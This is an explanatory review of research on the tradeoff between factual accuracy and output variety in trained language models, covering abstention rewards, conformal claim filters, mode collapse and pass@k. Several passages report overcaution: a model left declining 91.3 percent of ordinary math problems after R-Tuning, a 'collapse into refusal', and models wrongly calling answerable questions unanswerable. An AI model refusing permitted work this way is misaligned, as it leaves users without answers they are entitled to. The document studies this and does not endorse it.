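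A measure of useful coverage would have to weight valid texts by how much users want them. For finite collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a large core of strings that can be shown to be valid from the examples, and a periphery of strings whose validity may remain in doubt. If users mostly want texts from the core, a model limited to the core loses little. But that model could be worthless to someone who wants something from the periphery, such as an obscure biographical detail or an untried idea for a proof. The theorems don't establish which kind of user is more common.

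### Which conclusions carry over

Some of the sharpest objections to applying the theorems to trained language models have come from theorists. Ganju and colleagues write that the stricter definitions of breadth paint the theory "into a corner" by implying that mode collapse is inevitable, a prediction "perhaps increasingly out of step with empirical reality". They don't dispute the theorems, but they propose adopting Kleinberg and Wei's milder definition of breadth and adding deadlines. Strauss and colleagues likewise treat occasional errors as unavoidable in practice and consider their rate the key question.

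Kalavasis and colleagues criticise an argument by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that all language models must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination as failing to identify a target function from an uncountable collection. Avoiding hallucination in this sense is so demanding that it is easy to prove impossible. For example, after any finite run of zeros and ones, the next digit could be either, so no learner can be sure of the rest of the sequence. A milder version of this criticism applies to requiring exact coverage. Kalavasis and colleagues cite experiments with GPT models on artificial grammars as an indication that modern models can balance validity and breadth, though imperfectly.

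The point about evidence does apply to trained models, because it doesn't depend on an adversary or an infinite sequence. True examples can lower the probability of a falsehood but never rule it out, so rejecting it requires something else, such as a regularity in the data or a label. When the data contain neither, as with a birthday that nobody wrote down, truthfulness training that removes the model's guesses narrows its output but removes very little that anyone could use.

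The theorems do not show that the tradeoff is unavoidable for trained language models. They do not rule out training that lowers the probability of false answers while leaving the true ones as varied as before. But they also do not guarantee that a given training method will do this, since a method that penalizes falsehoods may also suppress true answers that resemble them.

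## What training for factual accuracy does to the range of answers

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training for factual accuracy cut some models' errors by more than half with almost no loss of correct answers. Other models scored better mainly because they said much less.

### Measuring errors and coverage separately

If a question has a short answer, a model can be right, be wrong or decline to answer. The share of questions it declines is its *abstention rate*. Long answers need a different method, because one biography can contain thirty claims, some true and some false. An evaluation program splits the answer into single claims and searches the web for evidence on each. *Factual precision* is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) defines the *level of detail* as the number of supported claims. An answer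 with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 80 percent and a level of detail of 24. Precision means little without the level of detail, because a reply with only one claim has a precision of 100 percent if that claim is supported.

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Suppose a model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers by all the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of 20 percent. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) leaves out the questions the model got right, which gives 29 percent. Counting only the questions the model attempted gives 40 percent.

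Wei and colleagues' own results show how much the downside of reducing errors can vary. They tested two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, without letting the models look anything up. The percentages of declined questions and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers removed per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
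| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 20 |

R-Tuning, an older method, more than halved Qwen's errors but also more than halved its right answers. TruthRL cut Llama's errors by even more and lowered its right answers by only 1.4 points. The abstention rate doesn't show this difference, because Qwen declined to answer about the same share of questions after either kind of training. After TruthRL, though, it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

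Models from different companies differ in the same way. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8 percent of the items correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.0 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Gemma almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

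All these measures describe the content of individual answers. Suppose a model knows twenty facts about a person and mentions nine whenever someone asks. It gets the same score whether it picks a different nine each time or always the same nine. The main reward experiments did not measure that kind of variety. Wei and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, but they used them to find questions beyond the model's knowledge and to take majority votes. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, took one answer per prompt and had the model always choose the most likely next token, which removes random variation.

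### Rewards for factual long answers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B with about 7,000 synthetic questions. They first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of its own answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

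F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · Q,

where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. Q is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. The first term already favors longer answers slightly, since one supported claim alone earns 1/2 and ten out of ten earn 10/11. The table shows what happened when they left some terms out.

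| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weighted heavily | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

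The model with the highest precision, in the third row, also gave far more detail than the original, but the judge usually preferred the original because much of the added detail was off topic. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. An answer can therefore contain more supported claims without covering more of what the user asked about. Adding the quality term mostly fixed this. The model in the fourth row made half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23 percent more supported ones, and the judge preferred it slightly more than half the time.

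That is about the best result anyone has reported for long answers, but Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce it. On biographies, their version raised precision only from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the published amount of training, so this doesn't refute the original result. They had more success with FLAME, a 2024 method that trains on pairs of more and less factual answers. In a model with 70 billion parameters, they reproduced its gain in factual accuracy, but not the published finding that it doesn't reduce helpfulness. It won 37.7 percent of comparisons against a model trained without the focus on facts, instead of the published 51.2 percent.

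Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with five such methods and compared the results on the same tests. None was clearly better than the original model. Of the five, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but it reduced the model's answers to almost nothing, from an average of 12.0 supported claims to 0.4.

Automatic fact-checking may also narrow the range of answers by rejecting claims that are true. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the automatic checker's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims had support. A reward based on such a checker discourages those claims too, and could push a model towards facts that are easy to find on the web. The audit was small, and none of these experiments tested for that effect.

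Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, scored each answer as a whole instead of claim by claim. The reward was 1 if a second model found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions from real conversations. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong or unsupported. A judge of general answer quality rated the model about as highly as before, whereas training it with a claim-by-claim reward lowered that score from 54.7 to 42.2.

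An all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is error-free 35 percent of the time, and one with thirty claims only 4 percent of the time. An answer that makes no claims always earns the full reward. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents training from producing such answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers.

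In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep uncertain ideas in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer. They checked each reasoning step against web evidence, labelled it reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answers without the unreliable material. They then trained the model to produce both the labels and the shorter answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised a score that combines precision with detail from 61.5 to 71.8. Training the model to decline questions instead cut the score to 24.2, because a model that declines to write a biography also leaves out the parts it would have got right.

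Luo and colleagues' method made the Qwen3 models' answers 56 to 63 percent shorter. Their score can't fully measure what was lost, because supported claims beyond the number expected for the topic don't count. If that number is 20, an answer that drops from 35 supported claims to 20 loses no credit. Luo and colleagues also tried the all-or-nothing reward on Qwen3-8B, and the combined score barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.8. This suggests that the reward's benefit depends on the questions and the scoring method, which is compatible with the biography result.

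Results for training on preferences are similarly mixed but mostly favorable. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that hallucination fell in seven models and that six of them were at least as helpful as before. The seventh, Qwen3-8B, had the largest drop in hallucination and became slightly less helpful.

### Rewards that separate right, wrong and declined answers

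TruthRL gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. R-Tuning instead samples 256 answers to each training question before training starts and labels the question "I don't know" if none is right. It then fine-tunes the model on these labels and the correct answers.

When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as errors, Llama-3.1-8B stopped abstaining. It got 42.8 percent of the CRAG questions right and the rest wrong. With TruthRL, it got 38.7 percent right, which is nine tenths of that coverage, and made less than a third as many errors.

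Changing the reward for abstaining changes how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Wei and colleagues tested three values of this reward on Llama-3.1-8B, this time with retrieved documents. The confidence levels and the shares of right answers can be calculated from their figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
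|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut errors by just 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The first increase removed few right answers because it mainly affected questions the model is poor at. With the second, the model lost more than one right answer for each error it avoided. This looks like a real tradeoff, but the original model was far from the point where reducing errors required giving up right answers. With the same documents but no extra training, Llama got 48.8 percent right and 43.5 percent wrong, and TruthRL improved both figures.

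Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward also scores an abstention above an error, since "I don't know" contradicts no document. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent. Its right answers fell from about 20 percent to 18, and it declined 55.2 percent of the questions. When the instructions required an answer to every question, the trained model got 20.6 percent right and the original got 20.2 percent, so the trained model could still produce the right answers it had withheld.

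Other training does make models decline too much. Llama-3.1-8B solved 83.0 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark before R-Tuning on CRAG. Afterward, it solved 2.4 percent and declined 91.3 percent. The model solved only 16.3 percent after plain fine-tuning on correct answers, so R-Tuning's labels are not the only cause of the drop. After TruthRL, it solved 84.6 percent. Amatya and colleagues saw a similar collapse into refusal when they trained models with another method, KnowRL, and either skipped its first stage or used the published learning rate.

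Their short run of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' long-answer method had an odder effect, making the model decline more questions on one benchmark and fewer on another. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share of questions it declined rose from 11 to 37 percent. Its correct answers fell by 18.5 percentage points, while its errors fell by only 7.5. On SimpleQA, where it knew almost none of the answers, it declined half as often as before. The method's reward doesn't address when to abstain on short questions, and the model seems to have become worse at judging this.

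When a model declines a question, it is not always clear that it should have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) re-asked questions that models had declined when "Unknown" was an option, this time without that option. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper concludes that abstaining here is a bias and not an inability, which is partly right. But a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, and for a user who wants at least 75 percent confidence, a model with 66 percent accuracy on these questions is correct to decline them. It is more worrying that the models attributed at least 94.6 percent of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable.

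Reinforcement learning can also help a model answer correctly more often when it has nothing to look up. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30.2 to 46.4 percent, while fine-tuning on example answers left accuracy at 29.5 percent. On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed around 5 percent. Reinforcement learning seems to help the model produce stored facts that it often fails to recall, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

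### Filters that delete uncertain claims

The third approach edits the model's answers without changing the model. A program splits each answer into claims, scores them and deletes those that score below a threshold. *Conformal factuality* is a way to set the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, no unsupported claims remain.

Suppose the target is 95 percent and someone has already checked the claims in 30 practice answers. For each answer, the method records the highest score of any unsupported claim. With so few answers, the target requires setting the threshold at the highest of these 30 scores. If a new question resembles the practice ones, the highest-scoring unsupported claim in its answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the 31 scores. That claim survives the filter only if it ranks first, which has a probability of at most 1 in 31.

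This argument works for any scoring rule, even a useless one. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't determine how many claims the filter keeps. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so a filter that deletes everything would meet any target.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much the filter removed from the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, both of which searched Wikipedia before answering. At the 95 percent target, the filter kept 11 to 43 percent of the claims, depending on the model and the set of questions, and 17 to 60 percent of the answers had at least one claim left.

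GPT-6 Luna lost the most on Natural Questions. Without the filter, about 65 of every 100 answers were fully supported, and the other 35 contained at least one unsupported claim. With the filter, about 83 were empty, 15 were non-empty and fully supported, and 2 still contained an unsupported claim. The filter removed 33 flawed answers but also reduced the number of fully supported ones by 50. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh split repeatedly into practice and test halves. Their earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found the same pattern with older models. At the 95 percent target, at least 95.8 percent of responses counted as fully supported in every test, but in one test fewer than 10 percent of responses contained anything.

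Much of this loss probably comes from how claims are scored. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar its wording and topic are to the retrieved passages. "She was born in March" and "She was born in May" would get almost the same score, although at most one is true. To delete the false claim, the filter also has to delete any true claims that score the same or lower. A filter with perfect scores would delete only false claims, but it still could not add facts the model left out.

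The loss can be much smaller. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter for step-by-step reasoning that accounts for which steps depend on which when it deletes claims. The filter reached 90 percent factuality and kept close to 80 percent of the claims. Even so, only 64 percent of the outputs without errors contained the correct final answer, since a chain of reasoning can avoid errors by stopping too early.

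The guarantee also requires new questions and answers to resemble the practice ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's claims to set thresholds, then applied those thresholds to the output of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality often fell below the target, most of all on mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the practice answers restored factuality to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

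## Whether truthfulness is what makes trained models less varied

Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than their base models, and truthfulness explains only part of this loss of variety. Robert Kirk and colleagues had measured the loss by 2023 in models trained on human preferences. Later studies have looked for its causes, and in the most detailed one, the largest loss came from fine-tuning on answers written by just two other models. Models also repeat themselves when truth hardly matters, for example when they write metaphors.

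Rewarding correct answers does make some models less varied, though. Nobody in this work trained models for factual accuracy alone, so the closest substitute is training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

### Variety before and after post-training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from summaries to mathematics. They then converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. They measured variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers to the same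 prompt.

By this measure, average variety fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully post-trained models. The *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording stayed equally varied or became more varied, so the models expressed much the same content in different words.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, calculated from the average losses Karouzos and colleagues report.

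| Models | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning from about 2.3 million example answers, all written by two other models. Instruct started from Think and learned from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. This suggests that narrow data caused much of the loss, although the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. *Fine-tuning* on examples does not have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the data.

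The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This may be because training had changed them so little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. Their variety therefore may not show that rewarding correctness leaves variety intact. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37 percent of the base model's variety.

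Some of this lost variety consisted of errors. A model that answers a sum with 12, 12, 15 and 9 before training and with 12 every time afterwards has become less varied without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on one set of programming problems and under 10 percent on another, HumanEval. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct programs were fairly similar in structure, which a comparison of embeddings can miss.

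Variety can also fall without a matching gain in truth. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, Think lost 79 percent of the base model's variety. Yet taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models often converged on the misconception. On story prompts, where truth hardly matters, Think and Instruct lost 63 percent of their variety, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

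### Similarity within and between finished models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. It collected 50 answers to each request from each model and reported on 25 models in detail. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

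Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. They looked at pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the original comparison implied.

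Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 more recent models. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the original result, and 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time compared it to a river. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people make that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

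A metaphor can't be false in the way a date can, so rewarding factual accuracy should do little to favor river metaphors over others. But measurements of finished models can't show which stage of training made the models similar.

### Problems solved in many attempts

For mathematics and code, researchers often use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on a problem one time in a hundred has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to 2.5 percent, although its score on a single-attempt test would hardly change. Pass@k doesn't measure how many different solutions a model finds to each problem.

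*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but reduces the range of problems they can solve.

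Later statistical tests support a narrower claim. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine published models with their usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed both an early gain and a later loss, and that narrow result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison by cutting off base models' answers more often. The following results are from tests with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems.

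| Trained model | Change in problems solved with 1 attempt | Change with 128 attempts | Statistical support for a later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The losses came from about 2 to 3 percent of problems, which the base model could sometimes solve and the trained model never did. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On problems like the second, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Giving it the beginning of a correct solution usually did not help.

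On these problems, the trained model lost coverage without gaining accuracy. It became less varied because it had converged on a wrong answer. One explanation, from Zhou (2026) in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, is that rare correct solutions may disappear before training can reinforce them. If training samples eight attempts at a problem and the model succeeds one time in a hundred, there is a 92 percent chance that all eight fail, leaving no correct attempt to reward.

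The loss can also persist over far more attempts. Chen Yang used correctness rewards to train a small model in four ways and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version that learned from example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

Reinforcement learning rarely seems to help a model solve many new problems. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points and found that most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. But *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception in writing formal specifications for programs. The trained model solved 96.3 percent of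 problems in up to 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 percent for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model could not, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved.

### How rewards concentrate probability

Reinforcement learning often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence between the two models. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety to the distribution that this objective favors. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

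π_base(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π_base(y) is its probability under the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two good answers, and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. The optimal probabilities then depend heavily on β:

| β | Odds in favor of the answer with reward 1.00 | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | About 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

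With a weak KL penalty, one of the two answers almost disappears, even though a judge might not be able to tell them apart reliably. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps some probability, but here a user would almost never see the less likely answer.

If two answers get the same reward, their exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. Suppose a base model gives one true answer 40 percent of the time, another true answer 20 percent of the time and a false one 40 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for truth, 0 for falsehood and β at 0.1, the optimal trained model gives them about 66.7, 33.3 and 0.003 percent of the time, which keeps the two-to-one ratio between the true answers. In theory, rewarding truth alone does not make true answers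 less varied. It also leaves any imbalance between them in place, so if the base model gives one true answer far more often than another, the trained model will too.

Training may not reach this optimum. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same true answer earns as much reward as one that alternates between two true answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the collapse onto one answer comes from maximizing average reward itself, not just from too little exploration. A KL penalty counteracts this, but only if developers tune it carefully.

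Rewards for factual accuracy can also differ between completely true answers. Under Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward for precision, for example, an answer with eleven supported claims out of eleven earns less than 0.01 more than one with ten out of ten. At a β of 0.001, that gap would still favor the longer answer by about 2,000 to 1. Such a reward could narrow a model's output, but the cause would be the scoring of detail, since both answers are completely accurate.

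### Raters who prefer typical text

Human preferences can make rewards differ for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored equally for correctness. Raters tended to prefer the more typical answer for helpfulness, meaning the one to which a base model gives a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its base probability. Their estimates of α were clearly positive, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

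Under the optimal policy, this bias raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Two equally good answers with base probabilities of 60 and 40 percent then end up at about 88 and 12 percent. More preference data would not remove the effect if the new raters had the same bias.

Zhang and colleagues call this bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but their measurements suggest that it is only one of several. On a poetry task, a base model with 70 billion parameters had a variety score of 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after training on example answers and to 10.8 percent after training on preferences, so more than half of the variety was lost before the preference stage. The people or models that supplied the examples may also have favored typical text, but the experiment did not test that.

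### Methods that restore variety

If truthfulness and variety were in direct conflict, restoring one should damage the other. The conflict in cut-off sampling does occur in practice. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) took unfinished texts, tried many possible next tokens and had the model complete each version. A second model then judged whether the results were valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the model's ranking, so no cut-off could separate them. Raising the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more common, moved probability to both kinds.

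If a cut-off discards 5 percent of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 8 percent of the valid texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps at which a cut-off cannot exclude every invalid token without also discarding valid ones. This conflict comes from the model's poor ranking of tokens, which was only slightly better in larger models. A model that ranked every valid token above every invalid one would not face it.

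Changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On the poetry task, the preference-trained model recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety with this prompt, compared with less than a quarter when asked for one poem at a time.

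Zhang and colleagues also collected 100 responses to each of 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". Their method covered more of the correct answers than ordinary prompts did, and nearly all its responses were still right. This is direct evidence that a model can become more varied without becoming less truthful, at least on questions whose answers it knows well. Obscure facts would be a harder test, because a model may invent answers once it runs out of ones it knows.

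The stated probabilities may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the valid answers to simple questions when the prompt just asked for all of them and allowed up to 100, and 77.6 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Human judges also rated lists of jokes with probabilities only slightly more varied than plain lists. On a four-point scale, lists with probabilities scored 3.01, plain lists 2.93 and single jokes 1.83.

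Rewording a request also increases variety, but it is less clear what the extra variety consists of. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images. The embeddings became much more varied, but the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They did not test whether the metaphors were still good.

Other methods change the training itself. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the base model rarely gives, until all good answers have the same probability under the optimal policy. They report that this made language models more varied with no loss of quality, and that it also worked for a model that designs molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare good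 answers get larger rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists further options, such as choosing training examples that are good but rare, or rewarding novelty directly.

Zhou's remedy is the most direct test of the tradeoff because it was evaluated on both accuracy and coverage. It applies the usual correctness training only to problems for which the base model produced enough correct solutions, and keeps the trained model close to the base model on riskier problems. In three training runs on competition mathematics, it improved both the single-attempt success rate and the number of problems solved in many attempts, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.
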